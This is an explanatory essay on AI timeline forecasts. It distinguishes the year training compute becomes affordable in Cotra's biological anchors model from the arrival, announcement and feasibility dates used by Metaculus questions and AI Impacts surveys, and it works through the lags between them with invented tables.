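# Compute affordability dates and AI arrival dates in timeline forecasts

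## Which event a forecast date refers to

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI (TAI). AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary between sources. TAI is AI that changes the world on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, divides the forecasts into those based on models and those based on judgment. For the first kind, researchers write down an explicit model and estimate its parameters. For the second, the organisers of a survey, website or tournament collect people's probabilities and pool them.

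Both methods yield a year, but the years often refer to different events. The best-known model, in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", estimates the year in which somebody could pay for the computation needed to train a transformative system. Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus instead use the date of a public announcement. A gap of several years between the two could reflect a real disagreement, or just the time between being able to pay for the computation and making the announcement.

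Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 with an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045, and point out that both may be correct. They think definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of this review for the RAND Corporation, and its human authors checked it.

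Even a single forecaster can give different dates for different events. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue, Cotra and her fellow forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each gave one year for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs and another for a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use. A table in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, has neighbouring columns for three different events: the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, "advanced AI", and the computation that TAI requires.

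### From affordable compute to economic effect

The events come roughly in this order:

1. Compute affordable: some project could pay for the computation that, by a model's estimate, training requires. The first such year is the affordability date.
2. Hardware assembled: a project has the chips, buildings and power in place.
3. Training run started: the project begins the run that will produce the target system.
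4. Training completed: the run ends and the target system exists.
5. Internal use: the developer's own staff put the system to work.
6. Announcement: the developer makes the system's existence and abilities public.
7. Release: people outside the developer can use it.
8. Deployment: firms across the economy use it.
9. Measurable economic effect: the change appears in statistics on output, productivity or jobs.

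Sarma and colleagues use a coarser scheme of three stages: a capability exists, then products and workflows incorporate it, then society changes measurably. The affordability date falls before all three. They mention definitions of AGI based on training computation only in a footnote, reasoning that the amount of computation does not determine what a system can do.

The order is only rough. A project that rents its computers doesn't assemble any hardware, and a company that built data centres for other business may have the hardware before the year in which, by a model's estimate, anyone would pay for the run. Internal use usually precedes release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have followed the same order. Internal use also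 continues after release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) limits its definition to systems available only inside the developing organisation, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that restriction because developers also use their public models for their own research. Internal use here has the broader sense. Some forecasts stop at internal use. For example, the milestone in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

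A company may never release the system a forecast describes. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed the matter, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. This is a small sample of opinion about the future, but it is enough to make a release date a risky substitute for a completion date. One participant suggested that a company might keep its full model and sell cheaper ones trained from it, in which case customers would get a different system from the one the forecaster had in mind.

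The last steps vary the most in how long they could take. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Such fast adoption does not rule out a long lag in productivity, because a technology can be widely used before it has a measurable economic effect. They add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment.

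A newer system can also overtake an older one before the older one has had its full effect. In the forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach Stein-Perlman imagines that the AI of 2025 would need ten years to bring about a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, while the AI of 2026 would need one. The 2026 systems cause the transition in 2027, though the 2025 systems could have caused it by 2035. The usual definition of TAI does not settle whether it arrived in 2025, 2026 or 2027. Stein-Perlman suggests that surveys should specify whether respondents are to give the date when something happens or the date when it becomes feasible.

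### Where a compute-based date comes from

Models like Cotra's measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. They compare the training compute requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed to train the target system, with the number of FLOP a project could buy. The requirement falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms, while the amount a project could buy rises as hardware gets cheaper and willingness to spend on one training run grows. The affordability date is the year in which a project could first buy the required FLOP. Suppose the requirement today is a thousand times what anyone can buy, the requirement and the price of computation each halve every two years, and budgets double every two years. The gap then halves three times every two years. Closing it takes about ten halvings, so the affordability date is a little under seven years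 away. If budgets stop growing, it is about ten years away.

The date depends heavily on spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a more recent example, using a model of how long a task AI can complete. In the model, slower growth in compute delays AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The paper presents this scenario as mainly illustrative.

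Nobody knows how much compute training will require, so the modeller spreads probability over a range of values. Each value has its own crossing year. The probability that training is affordable by 2040 is the total probability of all the values that a project could afford by then. Repeating this calculation for every year gives a rising curve of cumulative probability, and the median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Epoch AI reports two points on Cotra's curve, a probability of about 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052.

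At this stage the curve shows only when the compute becomes affordable, but it is often read as showing when transformative AI arrives. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky tells them they can roughly take the report's main chart as the probability that transformative AI is developed by each year, though the report itself has some extra nuance. This reading implicitly assumes that transformative AI is developed as soon as the compute is affordable.

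### Adding the lag

Let A be the affordability date, D the date of the event that a forecaster asks about, and L the lag between them:

D = A + L

If L is a fixed number of years, the event has happened by year t exactly when training was affordable by year t − L, so

P(D by year t) = P(A by year t − L)

If L is known, the curve shifts right by L years and keeps its shape. If L is uncertain and independent of A, the curve for D is an average of shifted curves, one for each possible lag, weighted by probability. This both shifts the curve and spreads it out.

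An invented example shows both. The probability that training is affordable is zero by 2025 and then rises as shown in the second column. The third column uses a fixed lag of five years. The fourth uses a lag of either zero or ten years, with equal chances, so the average is still five.

| Year | Training affordable | Event, lag of 5 years | Event, lag of 0 or 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
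| 2035 | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2045 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 2055 | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| 2060 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 2065 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 15% for 2035 in the last column is the average of two equally weighted cases. With no lag, training must be affordable by 2035, which has a 30% probability, and with a ten-year lag, it must have been affordable by 2025, which has a probability of zero. Both lags put the median at 2045, but with linear interpolation between the rows, the gap between the 10% and 90% years grows from 20 years to 25.

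The medians agree only because the lag in the example is symmetric. Real delays are more likely to be lopsided, usually short and occasionally very long. If the lag has a four-in-five chance of being zero and a one-in-five chance of being 25 years, its average is still five years, but the median for D moves only to about 2043, while the 90% year moves to 2065. Adding an average delay to a median date therefore doesn't generally give the correct median.

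The other assumption, that L is independent of A, is weaker. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thinks her model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and understates it in the long term, because researchers will probably have found other paths. If she is right, L tends to be positive when A is early and negative when A is late. This moves the early dates later and the late dates earlier, so the forecast for D can be narrower than the forecast for A.

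Part of any lag between affordability and arrival is the time the training run takes. A budget determines how many operations a developer can buy, but not how quickly the machines perform them. In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan suggested to Cotra that a run of 10^30 FLOP on a computer doing 10^20 FLOP per second would take decades. (It would take 10^10 seconds, which is more than 300 years.) Cotra answered that much of the work can be done in parallel. With 100 million training examples, a developer might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She thought this would probably work for the low and middle range of her estimates but was unsure about the high end, where training time might stretch the late tail of the forecast.

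The lag can be negative because A is the date for one particular route, and a developer may reach the target by another. Cotra told Filan that programmers might write some of the system by hand, or that several specialised models might together have a transformative effect before anyone could afford to train a single model that would. Karnofsky adds that AI that falls short of the target could still earn a lot of money or make computation cheaper. The large run would then become affordable sooner than projected, which changes A but not L.

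At the other extreme, L may have no upper limit. Training also takes data, researchers, and an environment in which the system can practise the task an enormous number of times. The objection Karnofsky hears most often is that today's methods, at any scale, cannot learn everything a human does. If that is right, more compute would not be enough, and the event need not follow within any fixed time of the affordability date. Forecasters can express this as a probability that the event never follows. If that probability is 20% and the lag is otherwise five years, the third column of the table levels off at 80%, and its median is about 2048 instead of 2045. If the probability is above 50%, there is no median. The same affordability date can have a short lag to training completion and an endless one to release, if the developer never releases the system.

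### The required lag

Usually nobody has stated the lag L, and the affordability curve and the event curve come from different sources. The required lag is how long L would have to be for the two curves to agree. At a given probability, it equals the year the event curve reaches that probability minus the year the affordability curve does. On a graph, it is the horizontal distance between the curves at that probability.

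The affordability curve in the table reaches 10% in 2030, 50% in 2040 and 90% in 2050. If a forecasting site showed a 10% chance of an announcement by 2033, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2063, the lags between the two curves would be 3, 3 and 13 years. A constant three-year delay would explain the first two lags but not the third, which would require either some chance of a much longer delay or a real disagreement about the late scenarios. If the announcement curve were above the affordability curve at any point, no delay, however uncertain, could reconcile them, because the announcement would sometimes have to come before the compute was affordable.

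A required lag is the delay that would explain the gap between two dates, so it still has to be checked against evidence of how long the steps actually take. GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release. Because that period covers only the time just before release, it does not rule out a three-year lag between affordability and announcement, but anyone attributing the whole gap to delay would need to account for the other two and a half years. Any part of the gap that plausible delays cannot explain must have other causes, such as different views of how much computation the system needs.

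The vertical distance between the curves can mislead. In the table, a fixed lag of five years makes a difference of 20 percentage points in 2040 and 10 points in 2055. Where a curve is nearly flat, the horizontal distance can mislead instead. Epoch AI's figures for Cotra's model are 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, an average rise of about 0.6 points a year, so a six-point difference between two forecasters over that period would look like a lag of about ten years. Her curve reaches 90% only after 2100, so the required lag at that level cannot be calculated from the published figures.

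## Cotra's biological anchors model: the year training becomes affordable

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Epoch AI restates her question as the year in which the computation required to train a "transformative model" might become attainable for an AI project. Cotra also writes of when that computation may become "available" or "affordable". "Attainable", "available" and "affordable" all describe what a project could buy, whether or not any project buys it.

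A transformative model is a single trained model that would amount to transformative AI (TAI) if many copies of it were running. Cotra told Filan that she defined TAI more exactly by a growth rate. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double about every two and a half. She uses this rate to set how capable the model has to be, not to forecast economic growth. She imagines someone adding the model to today's economy, which would then double within a couple of years. The date she calculates comes before anyone has trained or deployed the model.

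### How the model produces a date

The first input is the amount of compute that training would require with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors, and weighted each one. The table lists her weights and Epoch AI's midpoint FLOP figures.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
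| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
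| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The horizon is how long a model must act before the results show whether a change improved it. For the last row, Cotra assumes nobody develops TAI this century, so her curve cannot rise above 90% before 2100.

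Cotra then assumes that the requirement halves every two to three years as algorithms improve, until it has fallen by one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate partly because researchers could optimise directly for that benchmark, but nobody can yet do so for a transformative task. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes her admission that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

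In Cotra's model, the price of a given amount of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude, then levels off.

Willingness to spend starts at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. When Cotra was writing, the most expensive run in a published paper was the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, at about $1 million. She thought developers had probably carried out unpublished runs for $2 million to $8 million. Such secrecy could delay the announcement of a run by years, or prevent it, but it does not affect an affordability date, which depends only on what developers can spend.

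Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. TAI might seem more valuable than either, so she allowed 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that leaves 1% of one year's GDP for the run. Although the ceiling is based on a hypothetical five-year project, the date calculation adds no time for one and assumes that all the money for the run is available in whichever year is under consideration.

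A simplified calculation combining these trends uses only the medium-horizon anchor and halves its compute requirement every three years from 2020. It uses the figure in Cotra's spreadsheet of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and treats the United States as the largest economy, with a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows 3% a year.

| Year | Largest budget for one run | FLOP it buys | FLOP required |
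|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |

Spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042, and the last two columns cross in 2046. Cotra's full model gives a later median, at least partly because her trends slow gradually as they approach their limits, while the trends here continue at a constant rate until they reach them.

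Her full distribution gives a probability of about 8% that training is affordable by 2030, 46% or 47% by 2050 (published versions differ slightly) and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Most of the 8% probably comes from the lifetime anchor and the low end of the short-horizon anchor, because the 9 × 10^27 FLOP that a project can buy in 2030 is far below the midpoint of every anchor in the table except the lifetime one.

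These inputs do not include construction time, the length of a training run or a decision to publish. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts tournament forecasters' estimates into the model and likewise describes its output as the probability that the compute is attainable in a given year.

### Development time inside the requirement

A laboratory that received an enormous computer in 2020 would have had to experiment before starting a transformative training run. Cotra allows for this in her definition of the compute requirement. When she considers what could make the long-horizon anchor too low, she counts current optimisation techniques together with any that "researchers could design in a few years of effort". Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which extends her model, defines the 2020 requirement more explicitly, as the amount of compute with which experts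 could train AGI if they had about two to five years to experiment with it and design the run.

The two to five years of experiments help determine how much compute is enough, but the model does not add them to the date. It compares the compute required in a given year with what a project can buy that year. If training becomes affordable in 2045, and researchers can only begin their experiments then, the run starts between 2047 and 2050. A forecaster who adds time to design the run is adding this same period, which already lowers the compute requirement but is not included in the date.

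In the simplified calculation, the amount of compute a project can buy grows by 87% a year until spending reaches its ceiling, so a project could afford a tenth of the final amount less than four years before it could afford all of it. After the ceiling, growth slows to about 36% a year, and the gap widens to seven or eight years. Researchers could do much of the experimenting with a tenth of the compute and have a design ready when the full amount becomes affordable. A delay near the bottom of the range, or none, is therefore more likely than the full five years, unless the important problems only appear at full scale.

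Cotra includes experiments in her costs. She estimated that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, and expected this to fall to between 2 and 10 times as runs became more expensive. However, the model doesn't allow any time for carrying out the experiments.

The training run itself adds a further delay, which could be very long for the long-horizon anchor. Cotra notes that such a model would have to take thousands of processing steps per second during training, because at human speed it would take too long. Suppose the model ran a thousand times faster than a human and needed 1,000 rounds of feedback one after another, as in the example she gave Filan. The run would then take anywhere from 12 days, if each round of feedback came after 12 days of experience, to 32 years, if each came after 32 years, which are the two ends of the long-horizon range. The long-horizon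 anchor has only a 15% weight and matters mostly for dates after the median, so this delay would hardly affect the early dates.

Elsewhere in the model, Cotra relies on the lag being short. She gives essentially no probability to a requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, and she reduces the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27. She argues that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least models with a massive economic impact. This follows only if companies act soon after they can afford to. If they usually took ten years, the absence of TAI in 2020 would be only weak evidence against requirements that had become affordable since 2010. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of the others'. It therefore has little effect on the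 median, but it mainly affects the two anchors that supply most of the early dates. A forecaster who believes in long lags should restore some of that probability before shifting the curve to later dates.

### Affordability as a proxy for arrival

Cotra told Filan that she used the affordability date as a proxy for the date of TAI. She saw reasons to expect TAI earlier, such as the specialised systems described above, and reasons to expect it later, such as the shortages of data and training environments. She also thought that a transformative model would not need the same balance of abilities as a human. A model that was far better than people at some tasks and worse at others might be cheaper to train and still change the economy. Her trends also stop at fixed limits, whereas real progress would probably continue at a slower rate.

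However, a project that has the compute may still have to make its system reliable, and the regular relationship between scale and performance may break down. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a collapse of interest in the field could also stop research, and Cotra did not try to model such events. Training data may also be scarce. The report's median requirement is about 22 trillion data points, and a reader of her 2022 update compared this with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text for training language models. Audio, video and human feedback could fill some of the gap, but collecting and preparing them would take time that the model does not include.

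Cotra thinks the delays outweigh the cheaper routes in the early years, and the reverse in the late ones. She guessed that the two roughly cancel out around the median, and she gave 2050 as her median arrival date for TAI, compared with a median affordability date of 2052. Epoch AI adds that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. The two-year difference is mostly rounding, so her implied lag between affordability and arrival is about zero at the median.

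The figures for 2036 reflect a little of Cotra's early adjustment. Her spreadsheet gives a 17% chance that training is affordable by then, while her stated probability of TAI by that year was 15%. The affordability curve rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2036 and passes 15% in 2034, so her adjustment amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Rounding could account for some of that delay.

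Filan asked whether the error from using a proxy was larger or smaller than the uncertainty inside the model. Cotra thought the error was considerable but smaller, since the model's range for the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The simplified calculation supports her view. In that calculation, the gap between the compute training requires and the compute a project can buy narrows by one order of magnitude about every three years until spending reaches its ceiling, and about every four years afterwards. A five-year lag therefore has about the same effect as an error of one to two orders of magnitude in the requirement.

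The delay between affordable training and AI arrival still matters when comparing two forecasts. Uncertainty about the compute requirement spreads the curve in both directions, while a delay shifts the whole curve later. If two medians are seven years apart, a five-year delay explains most of the difference, however wide the distributions are.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky expects AI earlier than Cotra does but gives few dates. He came closest to giving one when he offered the economist Bryan Caplan a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

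Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors, but his more basic objection was that compute does not determine when AI arrives. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he expected a change of method too large to count as a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The retrospective compares this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could build in 1920. A forecaster in 1890 might have worked out when an inventor could afford a powerful enough engine, but that would not have given the date of the first flight, because the inventor also needed a working design.

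In terms of D = A + L, the objection is that D depends on ideas whose timing has little to do with A, so L could be almost anything. Yudkowsky still argues that TAI will probably come early, either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because something else replaces it. If deep learning would otherwise take until the 2050s, he expects people to spend the intervening decades looking for something better and probably find it. Cotra makes the same kind of adjustment when she says that her model's probabilities are too low for late years. She thinks the search for other methods begins to outweigh the delays around 2050, while he thinks this happens well before then.

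The retrospective finds no such change of method by 2026. It attributes the model's late dates mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress, which affects A but not L. If that is correct, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but so far the reason has been different from the one he stressed. His objection to the method remains unresolved, because one bad input can make a forecast wrong even when compute is the main constraint.

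Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report does not make. He argued that Cotra does not claim to know how developers will build TAI and does not treat her compute estimates as a complete timeline forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised but still finds the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates, though he does not expect it to identify the right one.

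Epoch AI suggests treating the affordability date as a "soft upper bound" on when TAI arrives, because training one giant model is a brute-force approach and TAI should arrive by the time that approach works, if not sooner. This requires the lag between affordability and arrival to be short or negative. If a laboratory has the money in 2052 but spends another eight years collecting data, the bound fails. The affordability date could also serve as a lower bound, the earliest date at which TAI is possible, but only for the one route Cotra modelled, since a cheaper route could make TAI possible earlier.

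Neither kind of bound makes 2050 a good estimate of when TAI will arrive. The median arrival date should be earlier than 2052 if the affordability date is an upper bound, and later if it is a lower bound. A fixed lag of five years would put it at 2057. The median stays near 2050 only if the reasons for earlier and later arrival cancel out. Cotra guessed that they do, but the argument about bounds doesn't support that guess. Karnofsky's reply fairly defends the report against the charge that it claims too much, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice that lay readers can treat the curve as a rough forecast of arrival, which amounts to using it to pinpoint a date.

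The reply works better for the decision Open Philanthropy faced. Cotra told Filan that the organisation mainly wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was plausible enough to justify spending more on AI risk. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the probability of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more. The model gives a 17% probability that training TAI will be affordable by that year. If TAI arrives exactly five years after training becomes affordable, the probability of arrival by 2036 equals the probability of affordability by 2031, which is 10% and just meets Karnofsky's figure. With a ten-year lag, it falls to about 5% or less. The model is therefore useful for this decision without an exact arrival date, provided that the lag is no more than about five years.

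Later discussion has mostly dropped the distinction between the year training becomes affordable and the year AGI arrives. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the report's main prediction as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s, and describes the arrival date as simple division once the available and required compute are known. When it judges the forecast to be about twenty years too late, it is therefore comparing an affordability date with other people's dates for AGI. Most of the twenty years may well be a real error, since algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. But if AGI arrives some time after training becomes affordable, the error is larger than it looks, because an affordability date of 2052 implies an arrival date even further from current forecasts.

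### The 2022 update

In 2022 Cotra published new probabilities for TAI: 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She called these her personal timelines and wrote of the probability that TAI occurs in a given year, so they are arrival forecasts. They should be compared with her earlier arrival figures, 15% by 2036 and a median of 2050, not with the 2052 date for affordable training.

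Several of her reasons for the change nevertheless concern affordability. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the simplified calculation, correcting this alone moves the crossing from 2046 to 2042, a large part of the ten-year change in her median. She also expected profitable early systems to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than her original trends allowed. And she gave significant weight to a lower-compute anchor, in which training takes about as much compute as scaling an ordinary language model up to roughly the size of a brain.

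Another reason is that Cotra changed the event she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because such a system would soon produce the more capable one. In her oversimplified example, people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, but with AI developers that made progress ten times faster, it would take only one. The new date therefore marks an earlier stage, and the time from automated AI research to automated science comes after it. That time is about a year in her example, but it could be several years if research depends mainly on large experiments, as one commenter objected, because extra AI researchers would then help less.

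Cotra was somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise language models. She concluded that either the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had believed. The second explanation would not change when training becomes affordable, but it would lengthen the lag between a trained model and a change in the growth rate. She considered the updates towards longer timelines much weaker than those towards shorter ones.

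The new forecast is still shaped like a spending curve. The probability of TAI rises by almost four points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. When a reader questioned this sudden slowdown, Cotra replied that spending on large training runs was growing quickly because it had started from a low level, and could not keep growing that way indefinitely. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, budgets would be harder to increase and the annual probability would fall. She was unsure exactly how this would work out, but her explanation assumes that TAI arrives soon after developers can afford to train it.

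The 2022 figures are therefore a forecast of when a less demanding system will arrive. They still depend heavily on affordability, but they include no separate estimate of the lag between affordability and arrival. Cotra had already considered delays from data collection and development when she chose her probabilities, so adding five years to 2040 for those delays would count them twice. A forecaster can add a lag to her 2020 curve without double counting, because the spreadsheet calculates affordability before she adjusts for arrival.

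## Metaculus questions and expert surveys: announcement, feasibility and agreement

Cotra's 2022 figures give the probability that TAI occurs by a certain year, without a definition of whether somebody must have trained, announced or used it by then. Forecasting sites and surveys usually define the event more exactly, but they don't all use the same definition. Metaculus uses the date when the public first gets a description of the system. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks when the system will be feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, asks when most members of its panel will agree that the system exists.

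### The date Metaculus records

Anthony (2020) posed the older of Metaculus's two long-running questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August and concerns a more capable system. Both titles now read "devised, tested, and publicly announced", three events that could be months apart.

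The weakly general system must pass a Turing test by convincing human judges that it is a person, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score in the top quarter on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. The general system must pass a harder Turing test, answer questions in many specialist fields, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the weakly general question, uses the first date on which anyone publicly describes the system and what it can do. The description can be a paper, a press release or a talk, as long as the public has access to it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general question on another forecasting site, has the same rule. Under this rule, the dates on which a developer built and tested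 the system don't matter.

Metaculus uses the date of a qualifying system's first public description, even if judges take a year to accept that the system qualifies. For the weakly general question, they can rely on a direct demonstration or on a confident, credible statement by the developers. If anyone disputes the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. For the general question, a committee with the same membership can also close the question by its own vote, without a demonstration or a statement. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the general system's Turing test was well designed.

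The older title ended "publicly known of" instead of "publicly announced". A copy of the question from March 2023 already had the present wording (Metaculus, 2023). The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept the older phrase for one question and used growth-based definitions in others. The two phrases mean much the same when a developer makes its own system public, but they can give different dates if somebody else reveals it first.

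### An invented case

Suppose a company finishes a system in January 2030 that has all the abilities needed for both questions. Its staff use it privately until the company publishes a paper in October describing what it can do. The following March, outside researchers test the system and confirm the claims. Metaculus would use the paper's date, October 2030, for both questions, even though the company finished the system nine months earlier and the outside tests came five months later.

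The date is less clear if the October paper leaves out some of the listed abilities. The company might report the system's results in programming and specialist knowledge without mentioning model cars, and the outsiders might then show in March that the system can assemble one. Such an omission could easily happen, because few developers have a commercial reason to report on model cars or old video games. The rule requires a public description of the system's capabilities, but does not specify whether the description has to cover every ability on the list. The date for the general question is March 2031 if it does, or October 2030 if an overall account is enough.

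If a newspaper had described the system in June, using leaked accounts from employees, the public would have known of it four months before the company announced it in October. June fits the older title and October the present one, but the date rule is more specific than either and accepts any report available to the general public, whoever wrote it. June therefore seems the better answer, provided that the article covered the system's abilities and not just its existence.

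The company might also improve the system between October and March. If only the March version has every ability, the judges are approving a version that the October paper didn't describe, and the rules don't specify how large a change makes it a new system. If neither the company nor anyone else ever publishes anything, there is no date, even though the system exists.

The lag between an affordability date and a Metaculus date includes the time to design and train the system and any period of private use, but not the time outsiders take to test it or firms take to adopt it. GPT-4's six months of internal use would count only up to the day the model and its abilities were first described publicly, which need not be the day customers got access.

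Because Metaculus ignores the date of the judges' decision, current forecasts can assign probability to dates that have already passed. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 25% probability that the date for the weakly general system would fall before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may think that a system already known to the public qualifies and that judges will eventually agree. Others may not have updated old predictions. If Metaculus used the date of the decision, only outdated predictions would explain the 25%.

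### How the Metaculus medians have moved

The table below gives Metaculus medians as of four dates. The last column gives the range of years containing the middle half of forecasters' probability for the general system.

| Date | Weakly general, median | General, median | General, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | not available | April 2030 | 2026 to 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | not available | July 2032 | 2027 to 2041 |
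| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028 to 2045 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2028 to 2036 |

The median date for the general system moved more than three years later during 2025 and then more than two and a half years earlier by October 2026. Any calculation of the required lag from this question therefore has to state the date on which the median was read. Both movements are much larger than a private period of six months or a year. The latest figures also predate a 5 November report by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that report the most influential new evidence behind a recent wave of alarm.

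The median for the weakly general system hardly moved in the year to October 2026, although AI improved quickly. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters are therefore probably not waiting for AI to master school mathematics. They may doubt that any single system has all the abilities, or expect a wait before somebody demonstrates the less useful ones. If the second explanation is right, and forecasters think a full description is necessary, part of the remaining time is a delay in reporting abilities AI already has.

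### Feasibility in the AI Impacts surveys

In its surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counts HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

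If the system in the invented case could do every task more cheaply than people, the answer would be January 2030 at the latest. Neither the company's secrecy nor the outside tests would change that.

Feasibility could also come before January. A respondent might count HLMI as feasible only once a machine exists that can do the work, or as soon as somebody could build one with known methods and enough money. The second reading puts the event close to Cotra's affordability date, because it leaves out the time needed to assemble the hardware and complete the training run. "Can accomplish" suggests an existing machine, but the instruction rules out only adoption, so both readings remain possible.

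The cost condition can have the opposite effect, putting the feasibility date years after the training-completion date. A newly trained system might do every task but cost more to run than a person earns, and it would not count as HLMI until it became cheaper.

AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, and respondents expect it much later than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 10% probability of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For full automation, the forecast reached the same probabilities in 2037 and 2116, which are 10 and 69 years later.

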